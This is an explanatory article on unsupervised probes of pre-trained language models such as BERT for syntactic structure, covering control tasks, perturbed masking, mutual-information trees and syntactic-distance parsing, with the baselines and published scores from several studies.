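# Probing pre-trained language models for latent structure without labels: what unsupervised probes can and cannot reveal

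## What it means to probe a language model without labels

A pre-trained language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The text has no grammatical annotation, yet the model writes grammatical sentences, so researchers want to know what it has learned about grammar. One way to find out is probing, which means examining the numbers the network computes to determine what information they contain.

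In most probing, a researcher collects examples that people have labeled with the right answer, such as noun or verb, and trains a small program to predict that answer from the network's internal numbers. An unsupervised probe extracts a candidate structure from the trained model, such as a phrase tree or a grouping of words into categories, without fitting anything to examples of that structure. Many of the founding experiments date from around 2020 and used BERT, which Google released in 2018, or closely related models. These models are tiny by present standards, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

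### What the model computes

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, also called a contextual token embedding. It is contextual because the layers mix in information from the neighbouring words. The word "bank" starts from the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan", but its hidden states soon differ.

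The mixing happens through attention. For each token, a component called an attention head computes a set of weights over the tokens available to it. These weights, called the token's attention distribution, add up to one and determine how much each of those tokens contributes to the new vector. When the model has to predict a verb, a head may put a large weight on the verb's subject, even if the subject is many words back. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its hidden states are 768 numbers long. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads in all.

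GPT models learn by predicting the next token, so each prediction can use only the tokens before it. BERT learns mainly by filling gaps, so it can use the tokens on both sides. According to *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), BERT's training procedure randomly selects 15% of the tokens in a text for the model to predict. It replaces 80% of these with a blank marker, and either replaces each of the others with a random token or leaves it unchanged. After a wrong prediction, training adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce that error, and no step uses syntax trees or part-of-speech tags.

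### Supervised probes, and why people came to doubt them

A supervised probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the model *f* computes a representation *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) of the input *x* at layer *l*, and the probe *g* maps that representation to a property *z*, such as a part of speech. The model stays frozen. If *g* predicts *z* well on sentences outside its training set, researchers usually conclude that the representation contains information about *z*.

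The probe *g* is also trained, which makes its accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose a hidden state preserves only which word it came from. A probe could still learn from labelled examples that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb", an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). It would then tag most words correctly, but only because the probe itself had learned which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about its input.

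They also found a way to measure the problem. Take every distinct word in the vocabulary and assign it one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. Then relabel the whole corpus, so that each word carries its random tag wherever it occurs. This is a control task. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the model cannot have learned them, and a probe can do well only by memorising which word got which tag. The measure of interest is selectivity:

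selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on ELMo, a 2018 model with an older, recurrent design. The table gives some of their results in per cent. The last row is for a different task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on.

| Probe | Task | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
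| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | Part of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | Part of speech | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | Grammatical head | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The three probes perform almost equally on the real part-of-speech task but very differently on random labels. The large probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, and in the last row it learns them better.

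Another check, the untrained-model baseline, runs the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. Hewitt and Liang tried a version that kept ELMo's vectors for isolated words and randomised the part that mixes in context. A linear probe on that network reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Selectivity separated the two more clearly (20.6 for the randomised network against 31.4 for ELMo), which suggests that the probe on the randomised network relied more on word identity. Accuracy alone would have suggested that ELMo had learned almost nothing about parts of speech from context.

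A control task gives each word one fixed tag, whereas in real English "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to such a task is therefore purely to memorise each word's tag, and that the task does not look much like natural language. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences.

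Researchers still use this check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the way to put probe accuracy in context. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe in that study could score well just by detecting a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat that control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

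### Taking the labels away

If the worry is that the probe learns the task from its labels, an obvious response is to give it none. Wu and colleagues offer this as their reason for a "parameter-free" method. An unsupervised probe works in three steps:

1. Take a signal from the model. It may be the hidden states, the attention distributions, or the change in a prediction when the researcher alters the input.
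2. Turn the signal into a structure by a fixed procedure. A parsing algorithm yields a tree, and a clustering algorithm yields a grouping.
3. Compare the structure with a reference that people have made.

*Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (2020) is a clear example of probing without labels. Kim, Choi and colleagues measured how much a model's internal signals differed between neighbouring words, split each sentence where the difference was largest, and repeated this within the pieces to form a tree. They then compared these trees with those of linguists.

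A probe is unsupervised, in the sense used here, if it is not fitted to labelled examples of the structure it is meant to find. Some unsupervised probes are also parameter-free, but others are not. A clustering algorithm, for example, fits the positions of its clusters to the data but needs no labels.

Supervised probes are also limited to what somebody has annotated, and Belinkov points out that the annotated collections often cover only English and certain properties. A model might organise language in ways that no annotation scheme captures, and an unsupervised probe could in principle reveal them.

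The drawback of removing labels is that they also define what the probe is looking for. Without them, the signal may fit several structures equally well, and the biases of the extraction procedure then determine which one the probe finds. Whether the signal determines a single structure is the question of identifiability, which is separate from whether the probe has memorised anything.

### Trees and how to score them

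Linguists draw the structure of a sentence in two main ways. One starts from constituents, groups of adjacent words that act as a unit. In "the dog chased a cat", the words "a cat" form a constituent: "it" can replace them, and they can move together. Constituents nest inside one another, so brackets can show the whole tree:

((the dog) (chased (a cat)))

The other way is a dependency tree, which links each word to its head, the word it grammatically depends on. Here "the" depends on "dog", "a" depends on "cat", and both nouns depend on "chased", the root, which has no head. A treebank is a collection of sentences with trees drawn by linguists. The Penn Treebank is the standard one for English, and most of the English scores below come from its *Wall Street Journal* sentences. An induced tree is a tree that an unsupervised probe builds from a model's signals.

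The usual score for constituents is bracketing F1. Precision is the share of word groups in the induced tree that also occur in the reference tree, and recall is the share of word groups in the reference tree that occur in the induced tree. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

Now take a tree that no model had any part in. The right-branching tree always splits off the first remaining word:

(the (dog (chased (a cat))))

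Below the level of the whole sentence, the right-branching tree for "the dog chased a cat" contains three groups: "dog chased a cat", "chased a cat" and "a cat". The reference also contains three: "the dog", "chased a cat" and "a cat". Two of them match, so precision and recall are both two thirds, and F1 is 67%. Counting the whole sentence as a group, which every tree gets right, would raise this to 75%. A probe that scored 67% on this sentence would have shown nothing about the model, because the right-branching tree gets the same score without using the model.

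This is why nearly every study of English trees includes the right-branching baseline. Kim and colleagues attribute its success to the fact that English tends to put the governing word first, as in "eat food" or "to Canada". On the Penn Treebank test set, the baseline scores 39.4, against 18.1 for random trees and 8.7 for left-branching trees. It scores higher on short sentences. Wu and colleagues report 39.8 on the same test set but 56.7 on sentences of at most ten words.

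The right-branching baseline can score far lower outside English. Li, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, report 21.1 for Korean, 1.3 for French and 0.0 for Hebrew. Word order is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since French, like English, tends to put the governing word first. Treebank conventions and preprocessing probably matter too. Every group in a right-branching tree runs to the end of the sentence, so a final full stop attached at the top of the treebank's tree is enough to prevent any matches. A score therefore means little without the baseline for the same language, treebank and treatment of punctuation.

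The untrained-model baseline can also be applied to syntax trees. Kim and colleagues ran their unlabelled method on a randomly initialised copy of XLNet, a 2019 relative of BERT, and got an F1 of about 20, barely above random trees. When they instead trained a linear layer on the treebank's own trees and attached it to a network with random weights, the score rose to 41.2, above the right-branching baseline. With the trained XLNet, the same supervised layer reached 65.1 at its best. On this evidence, dropping the labels removes much of the original doubt, which was that a probe can score well by learning from its labels even when the network has learned nothing.

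Dependency trees are scored more simply, by the attachment score, which is the share of words that the induced tree links to the correct head. Its undirected version ignores which word in a link is the head. This matters in an example from Wu and colleagues, whose method made "on" the head of "Sunday" in "It closed on Sunday", whereas the reference makes "Sunday" the head of "on". If the induced tree also makes "closed" the head of "on" and the rest of it is right, only one of the three words below the root has the correct head, but two of the three links join the right pair of words. Wu and colleagues regard such trees as syntactically valid too, but built on another convention. The baseline for dependencies is a chain that links each word to its neighbour. In "the dog chased a cat", linking each word to the next as its head gives three of the four words below the root their correct head.

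### Where the labels come back

A method that uses no labels in its central step can still depend on them elsewhere. The most consequential form of this indirect supervision is using labels to choose the method's settings.

Kim and colleagues compared 348 combinations of representation and distance measure for a model the size of the smaller BERT. Hidden states from the 12 layers, with three distance measures, give 36 combinations. The 12 attention heads in each layer and their average, with two distance measures, give the other 312. They trained none of these combinations on trees, but they used a validation set of labelled trees to choose the best one for each model, and the published score is for that combination.

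Li and colleagues argue that results of this kind are "not truly unsupervised". They tested a parser that considers every possible tree for a sentence and returns the one with the best total score. Using signals from the smaller version of BERT, the parser reached 42.7 when labelled trees guided the choice of heads and settings. It reached 29.3 when the heads were ranked by the parser's own scores, without labels, and 37.1 with the better unlabelled ranking that Li and colleagues contributed. For this model, then, the probe beat the right-branching baseline of 39.4, which ignores the model, only when labelled trees guided those choices.

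Even a few labels used for tuning can change an unsupervised method's results substantially. *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (Shi, Livescu and Gimpel, 2020) studies systems that learn to parse from raw text. These are not probes of a finished model, but researchers tune them in the same way. One system, ON-LSTM, improved from 39.0 to 51.5 when tuned with 15 labelled sentences, while another, the Compound PCFG, stayed at 39.2, so the effect varies a lot. The paper also compares these systems with an ordinary supervised parser trained on the kind of labels used for tuning. With 55 labelled sentences, 50 for training and 5 for tuning, the supervised parser reached 55.5, higher than any of the unsupervised systems.

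Labels can also enter as hints about the answer. Wu and colleagues take the root of each sentence's tree from the reference because their signal does not reveal it. They acknowledge that this may raise their results slightly, and they give the baselines the same hint to keep the comparison fair. The dataset can also supply a hint. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that even contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth without truth labels, needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

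Scoring necessarily uses labels. A clustering algorithm returns numbered groups, and somebody has to decide that group 17 is "adjectives". A common rule gives each cluster the reference label that most of its members carry. This can inflate accuracy when there are many clusters. With one cluster per word occurrence, accuracy would be 100% even though the grouping would be worthless. For trees, errors are defined by comparison with a reference treebank, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an unsupervised parser may produce good trees that clash with the treebank's conventions. Labels used only for scoring cannot have shaped the induced structure, so they are much less of a problem than labels used to choose the layer, but they still determine which discoveries count as successes.

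### Recoverable, used, known

Kim and colleagues ask in their title whether language models are "aware" of phrases, but their experiment measures how closely induced trees match those in a treebank. Papers in this area often conflate these kinds of claims, so three claims need separate definitions.

A structure is *recoverable* if some procedure can extract it from the model, whether or not the model relies on it. This is a claim about information, which is common in the physical world. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although no cognitive system is involved.

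A model *uses* a structure if altering that structure inside the model changes its behaviour in the way the structure predicts. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" heads the subject phrase. If a model relies on that phrase structure to choose the verb, altering its internal state so that "cabinet" becomes the head should push the prediction from "are" towards "is". Use in this sense is relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion by Harding that requires the system to draw on the information in its activations to perform the task in question.

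The claim that a model *knows* a structure is the strongest and the least settled. Here it means that the model has an internal state that represents the structure, guides the model's behavior, and can be wrong. The last condition comes from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which lists information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation as the criteria for representation. For example, a state that represents two words as forming a phrase should be able to occur when they do not form one, and the model should then make corresponding errors. Philosophers disagree about whether this condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* omits it on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves.

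## Trees from the effect of hiding one word on the prediction of another

BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, and hiding a second word usually changes the prediction. In "the dog chased a cat", hiding "chased" probably hurts the prediction of "cat" more than hiding "the" does. Wu and colleagues' unsupervised probe, perturbed masking, measures how much hiding each word affects the prediction of every other word and builds a tree from the measurements.

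### Measuring the impact of one word on another

Take a sentence x with words x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>T</sub>. To find the impact of word x<sub>j</sub> on word x<sub>i</sub>:

1. Replace x<sub>i</sub> with the blank marker, run BERT, and record the vector at position *i*. BERT's guess for the missing word comes from this vector.
2. Replace x<sub>j</sub> with the blank marker as well, run BERT again, and record the new vector at position *i*.
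3. Measure how far the vector has moved.

In symbols, where H(…)<sub>i</sub> is the vector at position *i* and the backslash means "with these words hidden":

f(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) = d( H(x \ {x<sub>i</sub>})<sub>i</sub> , H(x \ {x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>})<sub>i</sub> )

Wu and colleagues tried two versions of the distance d. Dist is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors. Prob converts each vector into probabilities for all the words in the vocabulary, then takes the drop in the probability of the correct word, x<sub>i</sub>. The two can give very different results. Suppose BERT predicts only singular nouns when "a" is visible, but also predicts plural nouns when "a" is hidden. The vector moves a long way, so Dist is large, but if "cat" was an unlikely prediction both times, Prob is close to zero.

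Repeating the steps for every pair of words fills a table called the impact matrix. The matrix need not be symmetric, since "dog" may affect the guess for "the" more than "the" affects the guess for "dog". When BERT's vocabulary splits a word into pieces, the probe hides all the pieces together and averages the impacts on them. It uses the first piece to measure the split word's impact on other words.

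### From the matrix to a tree

Here is an invented matrix for "the dog chased a cat". Each row is a word BERT must guess, and each column is a second word hidden along with it.

| | the | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | – | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **dog** | 5 | – | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **chased** | 1 | 4 | – | 1 | 4 |
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | 6 |
| **cat** | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | – |

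For a dependency tree, each cell is the weight of a possible link, with the column word as head and the row word as its dependent. This assumes that a head has a large impact on its dependents. Suppose the root is "chased". If we take the largest number in each of the other rows, "the" and "dog" become each other's heads, so the links do not form a tree. A maximum spanning tree algorithm finds the tree with the largest total weight. It links "dog" to "chased" instead, which has the second-largest number in the row for "dog", one point lower. The result links "the" to "dog", "dog" to "chased", "a" to "cat" and "cat" to "chased", for a total of 6 + 4 + 6 + 5 = 21, and matches the linguists' tree. Wu and colleagues used both the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which allows links to cross, and Eisner's, which does not.

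For constituents, their parser, MART, works from the top down. It looks for the split that keeps the average impact high within each piece and low between the pieces, and then splits the pieces in the same way. One simple score of this kind adds the average impact within the left piece to that within the right piece, and subtracts the average impact in each direction between them. A single word counts as zero. For the matrix above:

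| Split | Score |
|---|---|
| the / dog chased a cat | −1.3 |
| the dog / chased a cat | 5.7 |
| the dog chased / a cat | 4.3 |
| the dog chased a / cat | −3.7 |

The parser chooses the second split because "the" and "dog" affect each other strongly (5.5 on average), while words on opposite sides of the split affect each other little (1.7 in each direction). Within "chased a cat", splitting after "chased" scores −1.5 and splitting after "a" scores −7.5, so the parser returns ((the dog) (chased (a cat))).

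### How well the dependency trees match

Wu and colleagues tested the dependency trees on WSJ10, a set of 7,422 short *Wall Street Journal* sentences, and on the English part of PUD, a treebank of 1,000 generally longer sentences. The table gives attachment scores as percentages.

| Trees | WSJ10 | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Dist, no crossing links | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, Prob, no crossing links | 52.7 | 34.1 |
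| BERT, Dist, crossing links allowed | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| Each word's head is the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Each word's head is the previous word | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| Untrained BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The untrained network scores far below the trained one, so the quality of the trees depends on training. The trained network beats the next-word chain by a much smaller margin, 9.1 points on WSJ10 and 6.7 on PUD. Wu and colleagues conclude that the relations they recovered are mostly simple and local.

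The margin also depends on the settings. Forbidding crossing links adds 7.1 points on WSJ10 and 8.5 on PUD, but that rule comes from the fact that English dependency links seldom cross, not from BERT. On PUD, two of the three combinations score below the chain. Wu and colleagues made Dist their default because it matched the labelled trees better, which is a mild form of indirect supervision.

Ignoring the direction of the links widens the gap on PUD, with scores of 52.1 against 39.9. Many of the probe's errors therefore link the right two words in the wrong direction, as with "on" and "Sunday".

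The probe takes the gold root from the treebank. Every link in a dependency tree points away from the root, so once the links are in place, the root determines all their directions. In the invented matrix, "chased" and "dog" have an impact of 4 on each other. A tree with "dog" as the root therefore also totals 21, and the root could not be determined from the matrix alone. The chains received the same root, but their links point one way by definition, so the root probably helped the probe more than its baselines.

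### Constituents and whole documents

The result for constituent trees is weaker. On the Penn Treebank test set, MART's F1 is 42.1, against 39.8 for right-branching trees, and on WSJ10 it is 58.0 against 56.7. The parser that produced these scores also has a built-in preference for right-branching trees, and removing it lowers F1 on the test set by 0.9 points.

MART and right-branching trees differ little in total score but more on individual types of phrase. MART finds 44.6% of noun phrases, compared with 25.0% for right-branching trees, and 50.6% of prepositional phrases, compared with 42.4%. On verb phrases, which in English often run to the end of the sentence, MART finds 47.0% and right-branching trees find 71.8%. BERT's impacts therefore contain information about noun phrases that a right-branching tree lacks, but MART loses almost as much on other phrases.

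*Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence* (Niu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) tested the assumption that words in the same constituent have a large impact on each other. For each pair of neighbouring words, it measured how high in the treebank's tree the two words first join. If the assumption held, neighbours that join low, like "a" and "cat", would have a large impact on each other and neighbours that join near the top would have a small one, so height and impact would have a strong negative correlation. On the test set, the average correlation per sentence was weakly positive, between 0.20 and 0.26 depending on the direction of the impact. This is a serious problem for the assumption, but MART averages over whole blocks of the matrix, not just neighbours, so it could still pick up some structure that this check misses.

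Wu and colleagues also applied the method to documents. They divided scientific abstracts into clause-like units, hid whole units at a time, and averaged the vectors within each unit. The reference trees link each unit to the one it depends on in the argument. This time the probe received no gold root. It scored 34.2 when links could not cross and 34.4 when they could, against 6.3 for an untrained BERT. But linking every unit to the previous one scored 41.5, because in these abstracts the main clause usually comes before the clauses that depend on it. The probe found 62% to 64% of the links between adjacent units but mostly under 10% of the longer ones.

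### Whether the trees show BERT's own syntax

Reviewers found these scores underwhelming. Wu and colleagues replied that the scores are a lower bound, since a better unlabelled method might extract more. They also argued that there is no reason to expect the probe's trees to match linguists' trees, because the probe uncovers the "natural" syntax that BERT acquired from plain text.

The lower bound is valid in the limited sense that a low score cannot show that the rest of the structure is missing. But only the 6.7 points above the chain baseline on PUD are evidence about BERT, and some of those may come from using the gold root.

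The second reply needs evidence that the trees are useful, which Wu and colleagues looked for in sentiment classification, where the task is to judge the attitude towards one particular thing in a sentence. For example, "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great" is negative about the fajitas and positive about the salads. They tried different trees in PWCN, an existing network that gives more weight to words close to that thing in a dependency tree. For this test they picked the root from the impact matrix instead of the treebank. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

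| Source of the distances | Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trees from BERT | 75.99 | 81.21 |
| Trees from a supervised parser | 76.08 | 80.98 |
| Position in the sentence | 75.23 | 81.12 |
| Chain | 74.39 | 80.82 |

Trees from BERT do about as well as those from a parser trained on linguists' annotations. On restaurant reviews, all four rows are within 0.4 points of one another, so the choice of tree hardly matters. The scores for BERT's trees and the chain differ noticeably only on laptop reviews.

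*Does syntax matter?* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with three networks and three English datasets. In one network, PWCN, BERT's trees again matched the parser's on restaurant reviews (80.98 against 80.89) but did worse on laptop reviews (73.82 against 75.86). The paper's tree algorithm allowed crossing links, which may partly explain the difference from the earlier result. In another network, RGAT, the parser's trees did better on all three datasets, although RGAT can also use grammatical labels that induced trees lack. About 70% of the links in BERT's trees joined neighbouring words, compared with about half in the parser's trees, and BERT's trees generally gave results close to those of a chain.

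They then trained RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, on the sentiment task itself and extracted trees from the retrained model. These trees beat the parser's by about 1.1 points on average. On Twitter posts, retraining shortened the average distance in the tree between the thing discussed and the sentiment words from 5.39 links to 3.55, compared with 4.26 in the parser's trees. The most useful trees were those that training had adapted to the task by placing opinions closer to their targets, so usefulness is a poor test of whether a tree is syntax. When the networks used RoBERTa's vectors as input, trees gave no reliable improvement. On restaurant reviews, a simple classifier without any tree reached 87.37%, and the versions with trees scored between 86.87% and 87.52%.

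A tree may also help a network without being grammatically correct, simply because it puts few steps between any two words. *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (2018) compares networks that combine the words of a sentence in the order set by a tree. Balanced trees, which keep halving the sentence and ignore its grammar, did well on several tasks. Among random trees ranging from fully left-branching to fully balanced, shallower trees generally performed better.

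*What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (Buder-Gröndahl, 2024) reproduced the scores of 41.7 and 52.1 on PUD, then compared BERT's trees with the treebank's word by word. The head differed for 58% of the words. If BERT had a coherent syntax of its own, these differences should follow some pattern that a linguist could recognise as an alternative analysis.

Some of the differences between BERT's trees and the treebank's match other established annotation schemes. For example, BERT's trees often make a preposition the head of the noun that follows it, as in "on Sunday". Most of the differences can't be explained this way. In 35% of them, the induced tree attaches the word directly to the root of the sentence. In "this will put new limits on", for example, "new" depends on "put" and not on "limits", which is not a valid analysis in any mainstream theory of grammar. The problem is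 worst in embedded clauses, where the head of a subject or object differs from the treebank's in 64% to 94% of cases, compared with 15% to 29% for subjects and objects of the main verb. In "that's not what we need", for instance, the induced tree attaches "we" to the main clause.

Buder-Gröndahl suggests that the main verb affects many predictions because it constrains both the grammar and the meaning of the rest of the sentence. If so, the matrix accurately records what helps BERT predict words, but reading it as grammar is a mistake. Although most links in BERT's trees join neighbouring words, the study also found that the average link is slightly longer than the treebank's (3.66 words against 3.52). A smaller number of very long links to the root could explain this.

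The trees may reflect some organisation in BERT that no linguist has described. But "natural syntax" is a weak defence of the probe, because any tree, even one from an untrained BERT, could count as the syntax natural to the model that produced it.

### Words that predict each other and words that belong together

If the impacts do not reflect grammar, they may reflect more generally how strongly words are associated. *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street* (Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova, 2021) applied perturbed masking to multilingual versions of BERT and a related model, BART, in English, Swedish and Russian. It tested sentences with words reordered within a phrase ("He did not go school to yesterday"), whole clauses moved, or all the words shuffled. The first two changes barely affected how well the trees matched the treebank, while complete shuffling made the match much worse.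 This suggests that the probe tracks which words go together, whatever their order, but does not settle the matter. A model that internally restored the right order could produce the same result, and BART's training includes restoring shuffled text.

*Syntactic dependencies correspond to word pairs with high mutual information* (Futrell, Qian and colleagues, 2019) supports the long-standing hypothesis that association and grammar largely coincide. It shows that grammatically linked words carry more information about each other, on average, than unlinked words the same distance apart. The paper measured this for parts of speech and similar word classes. Building a tree from association, however, would require the linked pairs to be the most strongly associated ones within each sentence, which an average difference does not guarantee.

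Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, tested this stronger claim. They used language models to compute contextualised pointwise mutual information, or CPMI:

CPMI(w<sub>i</sub>; w<sub>j</sub>) = log [ p(w<sub>i</sub> | sentence with w<sub>i</sub> hidden) / p(w<sub>i</sub> | sentence with w<sub>i</sub> and w<sub>j</sub> hidden) ]

CPMI is close to the Prob version of perturbed masking, but it subtracts the logarithms of the two probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. If seeing "chased" raises the probability of "cat" from 0.005 to 0.02, Prob is 0.015, but CPMI is 2 in base-2 logarithms because the probability has quadrupled. An increase from 0.5 to 0.515 gives the same Prob but a CPMI of about 0.04.

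Hoover and colleagues added up the CPMI in both directions for each pair of words, and extracted the tree without crossing links that had the largest total. On 1,700 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, they got these undirected attachment scores:

| Trees | Score |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring words linked | 49 |
| DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) | 48 |
| BERT, large | 47 |
| BERT, base | 46 |
| XLNet, base | 45 |
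| Word2Vec (word associations without sentence context) | 39 |
| Random trees | 22 |

Context helps, since every BERT model beats Word2Vec. But no model beats a baseline that links adjacent words, and such links make up much of what the models get right. In the trees from the smaller BERT, 72% of the links join adjacent words, compared with 49% in the treebank. The large BERT recovers 81% of the treebank's links between adjacent words but only 13% of the longer ones, compared with 10% for random trees.

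Hoover and colleagues tested several explanations for the poor match with grammar that would leave the hypothesis intact. One was that the meanings of particular words might obscure the grammar, since "ravens" goes with "flew" for reasons unrelated to syntax. They therefore computed the same quantity for parts of speech instead of words, using a small supervised probe to predict the tags, but the best score was still 48. Another was that the models might be too weak, but the scores were no higher on sentences that the models predicted well. When they trained a BERT from scratch, the match with grammar peaked after 100,000 steps, while its predictions kept improving until about a million. A model also trained to reconstruct treebank trees scored 45, against 44 for an ordinary model of the same kind. In 20 languages, multilingual BERT usually scored about the same as linking neighbouring words,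 or worse. It did better in German (46 against 42) and much worse in Korean (49 against 58).

Zhang and Hashimoto (2021) reported a more optimistic result at almost the same time, in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*. CPMI depends on how well a particular word, such as "chased", predicts another, such as "cat". They argue that this is the wrong thing to measure, and instead average over the many words that BERT might put in the two positions, which measures how far the positions constrain each other in general. On 389 short sentences, this raised the undirected score from 52.4 to 58.7, above the 54.1 for linking neighbouring words and the 55.9 for a classic unsupervised parser from 2004.

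The method scored only 4.6 points higher overall than a chain linking neighbouring words, but the improvement comes from relations that the chain tends to miss. The method found 59% of the links between verbs and their direct objects, against 30% for the chain, and 43% of the links between coordinated words such as "A" and "B" in "A and B", against 8%. It did much worse than the chain on numbers (51% against 93%). Zhang and Hashimoto regard some of the mismatches as a different definition of dependence rather than errors. In one sentence, for example, their method linked "or" to "either", which do predict each other. Their argument resembles the "natural syntax" reply but claims less, because they specify what the links measure.

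These studies do not fully refute perturbed masking. On PUD, Hoover and colleagues' trees from multilingual BERT scored 43, while Wu and colleagues' trees from an English BERT, built with Dist, scored 52. The two models differ, but Wu and colleagues also found that Dist did better than Prob, which measures only how well one word predicts another. With Prob, the advantage over the chain shrank to 3.2 points on WSJ10 and disappeared on PUD. Any grammatical information Dist adds must therefore come from the rest of the vector, which reflects the whole range of words that would fit the gap. Later perturbation methods alter whole phrases instead of single words.

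### Splitting Chinese text into words

The same signal has a more practical use in Chinese, where writing has no spaces between words. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Word Segmentation with BERT Oriented Probing and Transformation*, used a Chinese BERT that reads text one character at a time. For each pair of neighbouring characters, they measured how far hiding one moves the vector of the other, and averaged the two directions:

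d = ( |H<sub>i,j</sub> − H<sub>i</sub>| + |H<sub>j,i</sub> − H<sub>j</sub>| ) / 2

Here H<sub>i</sub> is the vector at position *i* with only that character hidden, and H<sub>i,j</sub> is the vector at the same position with the character at position *j* hidden too. If d is above 10, the two characters belong to the same word. Otherwise, a word boundary falls between them.

On two standard test sets, PKU and MSR, this probe alone reached F1 scores of 74.8 and 72.5, below the 81.1 and 81.7 of the best earlier methods without labels, which relied on statistics of character sequences. Li, Song and colleagues raised the scores to 84.1 and 83.0 by treating the probe's most confident decisions as training labels and fine-tuning BERT on them over several rounds. Because fine-tuning changed the model, the full system's score no longer measures what the original BERT contained. Some of the system's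 remaining errors are matters of convention, such as splitting the Chinese for "city government" into two words where the reference has one.

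## Trees from the distance between neighbouring words

Perturbed masking has to run BERT again for every pair of words. The method Kim and colleagues published the same year runs the model once per sentence, without masking any words. It compares the model's internal signals for each word with those for the next word, and splits the sentence where they differ most.

### From distances to a tree

A sentence of *n* words has *n* − 1 gaps between neighbours. The distance at gap *i* is

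d<sub>i</sub> = f( g(w<sub>i</sub>), g(w<sub>i+1</sub>) )

where g takes a signal for each word from the model and f measures how much two signals differ. Suppose the four gaps in "the dog chased a cat" have the distances 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1:

1. The largest distance, 0.9, lies between "dog" and "chased", so the first cut gives "the dog" and "chased a cat".
2. "The dog" has only one gap left, so it splits into its two words.
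3. In "chased a cat", 0.5 is larger than 0.1, so the cut falls after "chased" and leaves "a cat" together.

The result is ((the dog) (chased (a cat))), the linguists' tree.

*Straight to the Tree* (Shen and Lin, 2018) used this procedure in a supervised parser, which was trained to predict distances derived from the trees in a treebank. *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models* (Zeng and Xiong, 2022) defines the syntactic distance between two words as the height of the lowest node in the tree that contains both. In the linguists' tree for the example, the heights at the four gaps are 1, 3, 2 and 1. The invented distances work because only the order of the gaps matters, and they put the gaps in an order compatible with these heights. Kim and colleagues hypothesised that a model trained without trees would order the gaps in roughly the same way.

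A group of words becomes a phrase in the tree only if every gap inside it is smaller than the gaps at its edges. "A cat" has one gap inside it, but a ten-word verb phrase has nine, and a single large one is enough to split it. If the distance between "chased" and "a" were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the first cut would fall there and the tree would be (((the dog) chased) (a cat)), which contains both noun phrases but not the verb phrase "chased a cat".

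The signal can be a hidden state or an attention distribution. One way to compare two attention distributions P and Q is the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ<sub>k</sub> (√p<sub>k</sub> − √q<sub>k</sub>)² )

The distance between two words is 0 if they attend to the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they attend to entirely different ones. If "the" puts a weight of 0.36 on itself and 0.64 on "dog", while "dog" puts 0.64 on "the" and 0.36 on itself, the distance is 0.2, as in the example.

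Kim and colleagues got the idea from pictures of attention weights. They noticed that the words in a group such as "the price of plastics" often had similar attention patterns, and that these groups tended to match phrases.

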